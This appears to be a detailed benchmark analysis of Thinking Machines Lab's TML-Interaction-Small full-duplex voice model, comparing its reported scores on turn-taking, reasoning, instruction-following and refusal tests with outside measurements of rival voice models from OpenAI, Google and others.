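Seeing the user made all three models slightly worse. Some systems began describing the user's appearance instead of talking with them, and others gave nearly the same reply with or without video. GPT-realtime's median response time also rose from 4.4 seconds without video to 5.4 seconds with it.

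Frame rate may explain part of this. Most of these models take in about one image per second, and a glance or a nod can be over in that time. TML-Interaction-Small might do better if it gets a new image in every micro-turn, or five per second, but the lab doesn't state the model's frame rate. More images don't always help. When Mazumdar and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5 more than two per second, its fluency score fell from 3.55 to as low as 2.33.

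VideoFDB lists no result for TML-Interaction-Small or GPT-Realtime-2. Developers can submit their models' outputs for scoring, so Thinking Machines could get an outside result without giving anyone access to the model.

### Tests written by the developer

The lab's results on TimeSpeak and CueSpeak are its best in this group and the hardest to check. The lab calls both tests internal benchmarks and shows a few example videos in its post, but gives no way to download the items. Outsiders could write similar items from the descriptions, but their scores might differ because the cues were easier or the time windows wider. The three video tests are easier to reproduce because the original datasets are public and the post includes the spoken instructions.

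A developer that writes its own test can favour its model without being dishonest. Its test writers know what the model does well and may also have written its training data. Only the lab knows whether that data contained thousands of requests for timed reminders. If it did, a high TimeSpeak score would show that the model had learned that kind of request, but not that it has a general sense of time.

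Speaking at a set time and correcting someone mid-sentence are new abilities that Full-Duplex-Bench doesn't cover, so the lab had a good reason to write its own tests. The low scores on the video tests are also mildly reassuring, because a lab that only wanted to look good could have left them out.

Other developers have disclosed more about similar tests. AURA 2.0's developers also used an internal benchmark, of only 25 videos, to test whether the model could start conversations without a request. Their paper, *Beyond Answering*, discloses that number, explains the rating scale, reports how often the model spoke per minute, and states that two people reviewed all the judge's decisions. Tang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings on 88.9% of 180 responses. Thinking Machines reports no such check for its judge. An 11% error rate couldn't explain a lead of 60 or 79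 points, but it would make the scores of 64.7% and 81.7% uncertain by several points.

Newer benchmarks from outside the lab test similar skills. *Recognizing Events Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces one for video instructions that involve counts, the order of events or a delay after an event, and the model must stay silent until the conditions are met. Song and colleagues also include tasks of this kind, such as speaking 15 seconds after water starts to boil. On their timed tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B with regular prompts scored 79.6 for timing and 0.0 for silence. A TimeSpeak score of 64.7% would therefore be much easier to interpret if the lab also reported how often its model spoke between the reminders.

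## Reasoning, instruction following and refusals

A model can reply sooner by reasoning less, so a short response time means little without a measure of reply quality. The lab measured reply quality with four turn-based tests: Audio MultiChallenge, Big Bench Audio, IFEval and HarmBench.

### Why speed costs accuracy

A text model can work through a problem in writing and correct mistakes before the user sees an answer. A voice model that has to start speaking within a second has little time for this, and it can't take back words the user has already heard. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) attributes a large gap between voice and text systems to this conflict between reasoning and responding quickly. On its difficult questions, voice systems that responded within 1.5 seconds got about 10% right, compared with about 54% for the best text result.

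The trade-off between reasoning and speed is also large within one model. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, raising GPT-Realtime-2 from minimal to high effort lifted its Big Bench Audio score from 71.8% to 96.6%, but increased the time it took to start speaking from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) gives the default setting as "low", one step above minimal. The lab's table has no column for "low", so it doesn't show how the model performs at its default.

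### Audio MultiChallenge

Gosai, Vuong and colleagues at Scale AI built the test described in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) from 452 conversations, with about 15 hours of unscripted speech by 47 people. It has 1,712 grading criteria, or nearly four per conversation. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *AudioMultiChallenge*, gives the same totals.

| Skill | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 132 | The user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe |
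| Instruction retention | 120 | The model must change its answer format after a certain phrase |
| Self-coherence | 83 | The user questions a correct answer without giving a reason |
| Voice editing | 117 | "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six" |

(The paper swaps the last two counts, but its scores fit the leaderboard's version. Gemini 3 Pro's 40.96% for self-coherence is 34 out of 83, and no whole number out of 117 gives that percentage.)

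In 42 of the memory conversations, the important detail is only in the sound. For example, heavy rain in the background of the first turn should affect the clothes the model recommends later.

The conversations were designed to be hard. Automated agents first looked for ways to make audio models fail. People then improvised conversations with GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, often using the agents' ideas, and stopped when the model made a clear mistake. This could favour TML-Interaction-Small slightly if newer OpenAI and Google models share their predecessors' weaknesses. The effect is probably limited, because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 46.9% of the conversations when Gosai and colleagues tested it.

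The model receives the whole conversation at once, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier turns as text. Only its reply to the last turn is scored. OpenAI's o4-mini checks the text of that reply against the criteria, so the sound of the model's voice and its response time don't affect the score.

The main score is the average pass rate (APR), the percentage of conversations in which the reply meets every criterion. In an invented extension of the yucca example, the user later drops the onions and asks for the final shopping list, and the criteria are six yuccas, no onions, and the rice from an earlier turn. A list with six yuccas, rice and onions meets two of the three criteria, so it fails. In the 2025 tests with audio output, GPT-Realtime met 63% of the criteria on average but passed only 20% of the conversations.

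The margins in this table come from Scale AI and correspond to roughly 95% confidence.

| Model | Thinking setting | APR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 48.5% ± 4.6 |
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 43.4% ± 4.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 37.6% ± 4.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 36.1% ± 4.4 |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 34.7% ± 4.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 26.8% ± 4.1 |

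The interaction model scored 43.4% without the background model, which is impressive for a model that works in 200-millisecond micro-turns. That score was higher than Gemini's with high thinking, although Goedecke argues that a model that fast can't be particularly intelligent.

Its 5.8-point lead over GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal setting is less certain. If we treat the two results as independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in 13. The 8.6-point lead over GPT-realtime-1.5 is much less likely to be chance.

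Scale Labs now also lists TML-Interaction-Small, at 43.36% (196 passes out of 452), which rounds to the lab's own figure. A second run would probably have given a slightly different number, so Scale AI seems to have either run the original test or copied the lab's result. The score is an outside measurement only if Scale AI ran the test.

A slower design can score higher than any model in the table. Gosai and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the transcripts of the 385 conversations that don't depend on sounds or interruptions. It passed 51.2% of them, while GPT-Realtime, which heard the audio, passed 24.2% with text output. Siegel, writing for Scale AI about these results, concludes that speech-to-speech models give up some "IQ" for speed and expressiveness.

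### Big Bench Audio

Big Bench Audio has 1,000 logic and counting questions, spoken in 23 synthetic voices. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* lists four categories with 250 questions each: judging whether an argument is valid, working out whether walking directions lead back to the start, counting objects, and deciding whether someone is telling the truth. A language model compares each answer with the official one.

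Here is a question of the last kind, adapted from the methodology page. Leda is truthful. Alexis calls Leda a liar, Sal calls Alexis a liar, Phoebe says Sal is truthful and Gwenn says Phoebe is truthful. Is Gwenn truthful? The answer is yes because Alexis must be lying, so Sal is truthful, and therefore so are Phoebe and Gwenn. Each step depends on the one before, which makes such questions hard for a model that has to answer immediately.

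Three of the categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would still score about 37.5%.

The accuracy figures below come from the lab's table. The times to first audio (how long a speech model takes to begin its spoken reply) come from a November 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

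| System | Thinking setting | Accuracy | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High | 96.6% | 1.14 s |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 96.6% | 2.99 s |
| TML-Interaction-Small with background model | Instant | 96.5% | Not published |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 81.4% | 0.81 s |
| TML-Interaction-Small alone | Instant | 75.7% | Not published |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 71.8% | 1.12 s |
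| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 71.3% | 0.96 s |

The 0.1-point gap at the top is not meaningful, because Gemini's own score at high thinking has moved by 0.7 points. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) gave it as 95.9% in March, a figure also from Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI advertises that GPT-Realtime-2 scores 15.2 points higher than GPT-realtime-1.5 on this test, but that is at high effort. At minimal effort, it scores 9.6 points lower.

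GPT-Realtime-2's response time at high effort has halved since May, from 2.33 to 1.14 seconds, and Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why. OpenAI may have made the model faster. The model may also now begin with a phrase such as "let me check that", which would end the timing before it starts to answer.

On its own, TML-Interaction-Small does far better than earlier full-duplex models. Artificial Analysis lists Nemotron VoiceChat at 27.0%, PersonaPlex at 19.1% and Moshi at 4.4%. All three scored lower than guessing would, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. This supports the lab's view that the developers of these models put latency first.

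### Why 96.5% doesn't go with 0.40 seconds

TML-Interaction-Small's 0.40-second response time is for casual chat, using the interaction model without the background model. The lab doesn't report how long the system took to respond when it answered 96.5% of hard questions, so the two figures don't show that it can do so in 0.40 seconds.

The background model raised accuracy by 20.8 points, or 208 more correct answers. The interaction model must therefore have sent at least about a fifth of the questions to the background model, and it may have sent all of them.

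Suppose an answer takes 5 seconds when the background model is involved and 0.4 seconds when it isn't. (The 5 seconds is invented.) If the interaction model passed on only 208 questions, the average wait would be

0.208 × 5 + 0.792 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 seconds.

If it passed on every question, the average would be 5 seconds. A first sound after 0.4 seconds would be compatible with both.

Because the delay figure is missing, 75.7% is the fairest figure to pair with the 0.40 seconds. The two figures still come from different recordings, and the interaction model may take longer to start answering a logic puzzle than to continue a chat.

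A high score is also unsurprising when a separate model does the reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, which introduced the test, reports that GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly as text but only 66% from speech to speech. Any good reasoning model from 2026 should do very well if it receives the question intact. The 96.5% therefore mainly shows that the interaction model hands off questions when it should, passes them on accurately and reports the answers correctly.

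Delegating reasoning to a second model is harder than it sounds. GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in July 2026, does this too. Artificial Analysis scored it at 90.1% with GPT-6 Astra as the second model, at medium effort. Astra would almost certainly score higher by itself, so GPT-Live-1 probably answered some of the questions without Astra or lost information in the handoff.

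OpenAI has disclosed more than Thinking Machines about such pairings. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) names the second model and its reasoning effort for tests that use one. Artificial Analysis gives a time to first audio of 1.34 seconds for the pairing with Astra, though that audio could again be the start of a holding phrase.

### IFEval and HarmBench

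IFEval gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Thinking Machines used the original typed version and a spoken one from VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants. HarmBench consists of harmful requests.

| Model | Thinking setting | IFEval, spoken | IFEval, text | HarmBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 82.1% | 89.7% | 99.0% |
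| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 81.7% | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 83.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 68.1% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 67.6% | 85.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 82.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 80.3% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

TML-Interaction-Small and GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal setting are practically tied on both the typed and spoken versions of IFEval. Scores differ more between the two versions than between these two models. TML-Interaction-Small scores 7.6 points lower on spoken instructions than on typed ones, and GPT-realtime-1.5 scores 19.4 points lower. Some of the drop may be due to the tests, because the spoken version may not contain exactly the same instructions.

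### The claim to be more intelligent than any non-thinking model

Thinking Machines Lab describes its model as "more intelligent than any non thinking model" under a chart that uses Audio MultiChallenge to measure intelligence. The model scored higher on that test than every other non-thinking model in the chart, though its lead over GPT-Realtime-2 is somewhat uncertain.

The claim doesn't hold on Big Bench Audio, where GPT-realtime-1.5, which the lab lists as an instant model, beats TML-Interaction-Small alone by 5.7 points. With 1,000 questions, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 83.3% for an even older OpenAI model, GPT Realtime from August 2025. The lab's system can score higher than both with the background model switched on, but it then includes a thinking model.

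In the lab's table, Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime scores 73.0% on Big Bench Audio, a figure credited to Artificial Analysis. But Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard lists a model with nearly the same name at 98.7%. Alibaba may have updated the model, or Artificial Analysis may have rerun it with other settings. If the newer score came from a non-thinking configuration, Qwen would be well ahead of TML-Interaction-Small.

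TML-Interaction-Small can fairly be called the best of the instant models tested at remembering and following instructions over several turns. This is arguably more useful in a voice assistant than solving logic puzzles, since most users will mention an allergy or change an order more often than they will pose a puzzle.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

Every HarmBench score in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which would fit a set of 200 requests. If so, TML-Interaction-Small failed to refuse two of them and GPT-Realtime-2 failed to refuse one or none. These differences are too small to rank the models. A model that refused everything would also score 100%. The lab says it trained TML-Interaction-Small to avoid unnecessary refusals, but it doesn't report their rate.

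The larger problem is that the requests were typed, while people speak to the product live. The lab says it trained the model to refuse in natural spoken language and to resist harmful requests throughout long conversations, while keeping its behaviour close to its refusals in text. It publishes no score for spoken refusals or for long conversations. The lab was already using VoiceBench, which also includes a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, according to *FlexiSLM* (2026), so it could have tested at least short spoken requests.

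OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives an example of voice-specific safety tests. OpenAI used recordings from users who had agreed to share them and synthetic speech that targeted difficult cases. The scores below are for the synthetic speech, and a perfect score is 1.00. Advanced Voice Mode is ChatGPT's earlier voice feature.

| Topic | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 |
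| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The scores on these prompts show room for improvement that can be missed when a text refusal rate is near 100%. Because OpenAI chose the prompts to be hard, the scores don't measure how often the models fail in normal use and aren't comparable with HarmBench scores. Refusing is often the wrong response to someone in distress, so a refusal rate can't measure how well a model handles mental health or emotional reliance.

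OpenAI's testers also tried child-like voices, impersonation and requests to identify a speaker, which a typed prompt can't reproduce.

Full-duplex speech also makes refusals harder to time, because the model can start answering before the user has finished. If only the last few words show that the request is harmful, the user has already heard part of the answer. OpenAI's system checks the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply or end the call. The lab's post describes no such safeguard for TML-Interaction-Small, and HarmBench wouldn't test one.

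TML-Interaction-Small's 99.0% refusal rate applies to the interaction model alone. The lab doesn't report a refusal rate for the background model, which might handle a user's difficult harmful request.

### The best scores in late 2026

In October 2026, TML-Interaction-Small still ranked second on Audio MultiChallenge among models with audio output, behind GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high thinking scored higher, at 60.4%, the best result among models with text output.

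The best models now score too high on Big Bench Audio for the benchmark to separate them. Ming-3.0-audio-flash leads the November leaderboard with 99.8%, or two wrong answers in 1,000. High accuracy also no longer requires a long wait for the first audio. Eleven Realtime v1 Max scores 98.8% with a time to first audio of 0.57 seconds. Deepslate Opal is faster, at 0.44 seconds, but scores 85.0%.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) introduces an in-house extension of Audio MultiChallenge with 25 to 45 turns per conversation, compared with three to eight in the original.

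## What outside testers have measured

By early December 2026, no outside tester appeared to have published measurements of TML-Interaction-Small. The nearest thing is its entry on Scale Labs' Audio MultiChallenge leaderboard, which may only repeat its developer's own score. Artificial Analysis had tested 43 speech models on Big Bench Audio by late November, but not TML-Interaction-Small.

Outside test results are most likely missing because outsiders still can't use TML-Interaction-Small. In May, Thinking Machines Lab promised a limited research preview "in the coming months" and a wider release later in the year, VentureBeat reported. Neither seems to have happened. In November, the company's announcement page still described the model as a research preview.

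Thinking Machines Lab has since released other models. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model in July whose weights anyone can download, and mentioned the interaction system only as something the company had "previewed". On 5 November, the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that accepts images. The model has no audio support, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, so it can't replace TML-Interaction-Small.

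The lab has asked for outside tests. Eight days after the launch, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered several grants of $100,000, each with $25,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising models. The first suggested topic was how to benchmark real-time interaction, and the lab called for "independent, fair evaluations". Another was how to detect dangerous requests in live speech and video, which the lab's own HarmBench test doesn't cover because it used typed requests. Applications closed on 19 June. The announcement doesn't offer access to TML-Interaction-Small. Without it, researchers could use a grant to build a better benchmark but not to check the lab's scores.

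Outside testers have, however, measured the rivals many times. Their results can show whether the lab treated those models fairly.

### The test that GPT-Realtime-2 led

In May 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal thinking came first on Artificial Analysis's "Conversational Dynamics" test with 96.1%. That test comes from Full-Duplex-Bench, on which Thinking Machines scored the same model at 46.8. The two organisations used different parts of the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis uses four scenarios.

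| Scenario | Version | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | v1 | Stay quiet |
| End of turn | v1 | Start speaking |
| User interruption | v1.5 | Address what the user said |
| User backchannel | v1.5 | Continue the answer |

It leaves out the other two v1.5 scenarios, talk meant for someone else and background speech. GPT-4o Realtime scored only 2% and 4% on these in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how well this explains the gap. It assumes that both organisations took plain averages and would have got the same results on the scenarios they share. An average of 96.1 means the four scores add up to 384.4. The pause and end-of-turn scores can contribute at most 200, so interruptions and backchannels must add up to at least 184.4. The lab's average of 46.8 means its four v1.5 scores add up to 187.2, which leaves at most 2.8 points for the other two scenarios, or an average of 1.4% each.

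The two results are therefore compatible if GPT-Realtime-2 responds to almost every voice it hears while it is talking, as GPT-4o Realtime did. The true figures may be a little higher than 1.4%. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its weights, and its scoring may be more generous than the benchmark paper's. It gave GPT-4o Realtime 89.8%, but the paper's interruption and backchannel scores for that model would allow at most 87.0%, though the versions may have differed.

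The choice of scenarios also changes which company is ahead.

| Model | Thinking setting | Artificial Analysis's subset | Thinking Machines' v1.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 96.1% | 46.8 |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 95.7% | 48.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 74.3% | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 72.3% | 54.3 |

By the same calculation, Gemini at minimal thinking could have scored up to 64% on each of the two missing scenarios. Scores that high would fit the 2025 results, in which Google's model was much better than OpenAI's at ignoring speech meant for someone else.

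Neither selection of scenarios is clearly better. In two of Artificial Analysis's scenarios a model scores by speaking up, and in the other two by not reacting, so a model that always does one or the other scores only about 50%. On a plain average of v1.5, a model that ignores everyone scores 75. But Artificial Analysis's subset can't show whether an assistant will cope when people talk to each other as well as to the device, as in a family kitchen.

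Artificial Analysis's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 VoiceChat* (2026) gives that model a score of 77.8% on the subset, the same number that Thinking Machines reports for TML-Interaction-Small on v1.5. The two scores aren't comparable, since GPT-Realtime-2's two results differ by 49 points. Artificial Analysis's November table also lists a different score for "Nemotron Voicechat", 52.9%, without explaining whether the model or the test changed.

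### Two ways to time a reply

The table compares Artificial Analysis's times to first audio from November with the lab's turn-taking latencies.

| Model | Thinking setting | Thinking Machines | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 0.40 s | Not tested |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 0.57 s | 0.96 s |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 0.59 s | 0.81 s |
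| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 0.94 s | 2.99 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 1.18 s | 1.12 s |
| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 2.14 s | 2.64 s |

The two tests differ mainly in the audio they play to the model. The lab played casual conversation, while Artificial Analysis plays the logic and counting questions of Big Bench Audio. Gemini with high thinking took three times as long to respond to those questions as to casual conversation, presumably because they require more reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal setting took about the same time on both, so its delay at that setting probably depends little on how hard the question is. At high effort, it took 2.33 seconds on Artificial Analysis's test at launch, longer than the 1.63 seconds the lab measured in casual conversation at xhigh, a setting that allows even more reasoning.

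The lab and Artificial Analysis also measure latency differently. The lab starts timing when the user stops speaking, whereas Artificial Analysis gives the model an audio file and measures how long it takes to generate the first piece of sound. If the system treats the end of the file as the end of the question, a turn-based model doesn't have to wait for its detector, but it isn't clear from the methodology whether this happens.

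TML-Interaction-Small's 0.40 seconds therefore can't be compared with the times in Artificial Analysis's ranking, such as Deepslate Opal's 0.44 seconds. If the model slowed down on logic questions by as much as Gemini did at minimal thinking, it would take about 0.8 seconds, roughly the same as GPT-realtime-1.5. The outside figures do support one of the lab's findings, that GPT-Realtime-2 is slower than its predecessor.

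### Live calls with people

On 24 August, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a test of which model people would rather talk to, which recordings can't show. Paid participants get a task and make two live calls, each to a model whose name they can't see. They then have to choose the call they preferred.

Fifteen of the 35 tasks require the model to use tools. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives the example of a new dental patient who calls to ask for Tuesday at 9:30 or, if that is taken, the earliest free morning. The model has to find the patient's record, check the calendar and book the slot. A language model later checks whether the final booking matches what the caller asked for, and the task success rate is the share of correct bookings.

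Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* converts preferences into Elo ratings. The gap between two systems' ratings predicts how often one will be preferred over the other. GPT-realtime-1.5's rating is fixed at 1,000. The results below are from a September copy of the leaderboard.

| Model | Preference (Elo) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1,046 | 74.6% |
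| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 1,014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| ElevenLabs Agents | 937 | 90.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 914 | 89.8% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, high | 908 | 94.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 881 | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 799 | 62.0% |

Gemini at minimal thinking leads GPT-Realtime-2 at high by 132 Elo points, much more than the ratings' margins of about 30 points either way. With that lead, people should prefer Gemini in about 68% of comparisons. Yet Gemini failed about a quarter of the tasks, while GPT-Realtime-2 failed only a tenth. Artificial Analysis points out that a call can sound as if the model has made a booking when the tool call has failed.

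ElevenLabs Agents chains together separate models for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis, which is the oldest design in the table. People liked it about as much as GPT-Realtime-2, and it completed about as many tasks.

Artificial Analysis reports that people generally prefer models with a shorter time to first audio, and that the preferred models also sounded more natural. The link with speed looks weak in its November table. Across the 24 model configurations with both a preference rating and a response time, we calculated a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the faster model always ranked higher. Gemini at high thinking is the clearest exception, with one of the longest waits and one of the highest ratings. But the response times come from logic questions, and Gemini may well answer a caller who wants a dentist much faster.

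Conversational Dynamics scores predict preference no better. Across the 19 configurations with both a Conversational Dynamics score and an Elo rating, the rank correlation was about −0.2. Gemini at minimal thinking had the highest Elo rating in November but one of the lower Conversational Dynamics scores. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had the second-highest Conversational Dynamics score, 98.4%, and the lowest Elo rating. Callers with a simple errand may rarely pause for long or talk over the model, so voice quality could matter more than the skills Full-Duplex-Bench measures. A large lead on v1.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that people would prefer TML-Interaction-Small in calls like these.

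### InteractionBench and the effect of network delay

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues at AveraLabs, 2026) tested seven systems on a voice benchmark. It is unrelated to the video benchmark of the same name by Song and colleagues. Each system received 221 items, all in synthetic speech, covering timing, short spoken tasks, whispering and volume, and memory for what the user said earlier in a long conversation.

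The table shows the percentage of items each system passed for timing overall, for three of the five timing scenarios, and for the spoken tasks. The cascade is a simulated turn-based chain of separate models.

| System | Timing overall | Pauses | Turn-taking | User backchannels | Spoken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 86 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 77 | 46 | 96 | 83 | 72 |
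| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 70 | 87 | 93 | 50 | 70 |
| PersonaPlex | 68 | 75 | 18 | 77 | 18 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57 | 50 | 97 | 40 | 8 |
| Cascade | 49 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Moshi | 41 | 29 | 4 | 70 | 6 |

With only 10 to 30 items per scenario, small differences in score mean little, but one difference is large. In AveraLabs's test, a murmured "ok" or "mhm" derailed half of GPT-Realtime-2.1's answers. On Artificial Analysis's subset, the same model averages 92.7% at minimal thinking and 95.7% at high, which is too high for a backchannel score of 50% if the four scenarios count equally. AveraLabs used a detector that relies on sound and played two backchannels into each answer. A different detector or different clips can evidently change a score by tens of points, so the detector settings that Thinking Machines left out could matter a lot.

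The researchers recorded every system as a user would hear it, so the times for the commercial services include network delay. GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's full-duplex model, is the only one whose server reports its own clock, which let the researchers remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds. Its timing score then fell from 86% to 56%.

The delay had hidden replies that started too early. If the model starts its answer 0.3 seconds before the user finishes and the delay is 1.5 seconds, the user hears the answer 1.2 seconds after their last word, and it counts as well timed. By the server's clock, GPT-Live-1 started early in 21 of the 30 turn-taking items and spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses.

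The pause test is especially easy to pass this way. The pauses last 1.5 seconds, and the rule forbids only words that begin during a pause. A reply that the model starts in the pause can arrive just after it, while the user is finishing the sentence. The user would call that an interruption, but the system would still pass.

In the lab's own tests, network delay could have made the rivals look slower and less likely to interrupt a user who pauses, although the lab published no pause results that would show the second effect. If the lab releases TML-Interaction-Small, network delay would also make users far from its servers wait longer than 0.40 seconds, and a reply sent at the right time could reach them after they had started speaking again.

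In one InteractionBench scenario, which resembles the lab's CueSpeak test, the model should correct a grammar mistake while the user is still talking, within 50 to 300 milliseconds of the wrong word. All seven systems failed all ten items. That window would be very tight for TML-Interaction-Small too, because it takes in sound in 200-millisecond slices. But no system passed even with the limit extended to one second, which a model that works in 200-millisecond slices should be able to meet.

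### What happens after a well-timed action

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,691 cases, 2,531 of them from real conversations, covering eight actions such as waiting, stopping and interrupting. It gave each model two scores, because a model can speak at the right moment and still say something useless. The first is the share of cases in which the model took the right action. The second is the share of those successes in which its later behaviour also made sense, as judged by GPT-5.4.

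| Action | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the user pauses | 98.0% / 85.4% | 99.8% / 95.7% | 82.2% / 45.6% |
| Ignore irrelevant speech | 79.0% / 81.3% | 93.5% / 73.8% | 32.5% / 89.2% |
| Take the turn on time | 38.3% / 82.2% | 27.5% / 83.0% | 36.2% / 19.4% |
| Give a backchannel | 1.0% / 50.0% | 0.2% / 100% | 6.2% / 60.0% |
| Stop when interrupted | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.0% / 70.7% |
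| Keep talking when appropriate | 70.0% / 57.3% | 57.2% / 39.3% | 46.8% / 58.1% |
| Interrupt the user when needed | 1.8% / 14.3% | 8.8% / 8.6% | 67.5% / 0.0% |
| Resume after an interruption | 97.0% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 90.3% | 61.1% / 28.0% |

The interruption results support the lab's view of its rivals. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted in 8.8% of the cases that called for it and said something suitable in 8.6% of those, so it succeeded in less than 1% of cases overall. This is close to the 2.9% that Thinking Machines reported for GPT-Realtime-2 on CueSpeak. Moshi interrupted often but never usefully. Freeze-Omni had the best overall result of the ten models tested on this action, at about 5%.

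Gemini also kept talking through harmless interjections more often than GPT-Realtime-2.1. This fits the lab's v1.5 results, in which Gemini at minimal thinking scored better than both OpenAI models.

A fast model might have an advantage in taking the turn, where scores were low. Dong and colleagues require each reply to come within an interval that depends on the situation. On average, the models succeeded in 60.9% of the cases that called for a delayed reply, but in only 8.0% of those that called for an immediate one and 20.9% of those that called for a slight overlap. Most of the models seem to leave about the same gap regardless of the situation. TML-Interaction-Small's average response time of 0.40 seconds should help with immediate replies, but it doesn't show whether the model varies its timing.

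The models were even worse at changing an answer while giving it. When the user signalled that the answer should be shorter or simpler, the models correctly kept talking in more than 85% of cases, but only about 5% of those answers became shorter or simpler. This task suits a model that listens while it speaks, but none of the lab's published tests measures it.

### The competition since May

The competing models in the lab's table were current when the lab published it. In June, GPT-Realtime-2 led the first overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026), scoring 77.2% with thinking set to high. By late November it was tenth, with 73.6%. The two scores aren't comparable, because in August Artificial Analysis replaced Conversational Dynamics in the index with task success and added the arena ratings. The index no longer includes a direct test of pauses or overlapping speech.

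Most of the progress since May has been on τ-Voice, a benchmark from the customer service company Sierra. A simulated caller phones an airline, a shop or a telecoms company with a problem, and the model has to solve it using the company's tools and following its rules. In the version used for the scores below, GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The model passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state, so a model that changes the wrong booking fails even if it was polite.

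The table gives the results as of 26 November. Sierra has since released τ-Voice 2.0 with a different simulated caller, but these scores appear to come from version 1.0, because GPT-Realtime-2's score is the same as it was in May.

| Model | Conversational Dynamics | τ-Voice | Preference (Elo) | Task success | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals in May** | | | | | |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 95.3% | 39.8% | 908 | 89.8% | 1.14 s |
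| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 72.3% | 26.2% | 1,092 | 74.6% | 0.96 s |
| **Newer entries** | | | | | |
| Phonic 1.1, high | – | 82.8% | 1,053 | 92.9% | 0.80 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1,013 | 87.4% | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1,053 | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 91.9% | 68.6% | 960 | 89.1% | 1.35 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 95.7% | 45.7% | 941 | 91.5% | 1.21 s |
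| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1,083 | 93.2% | 1.18 s |

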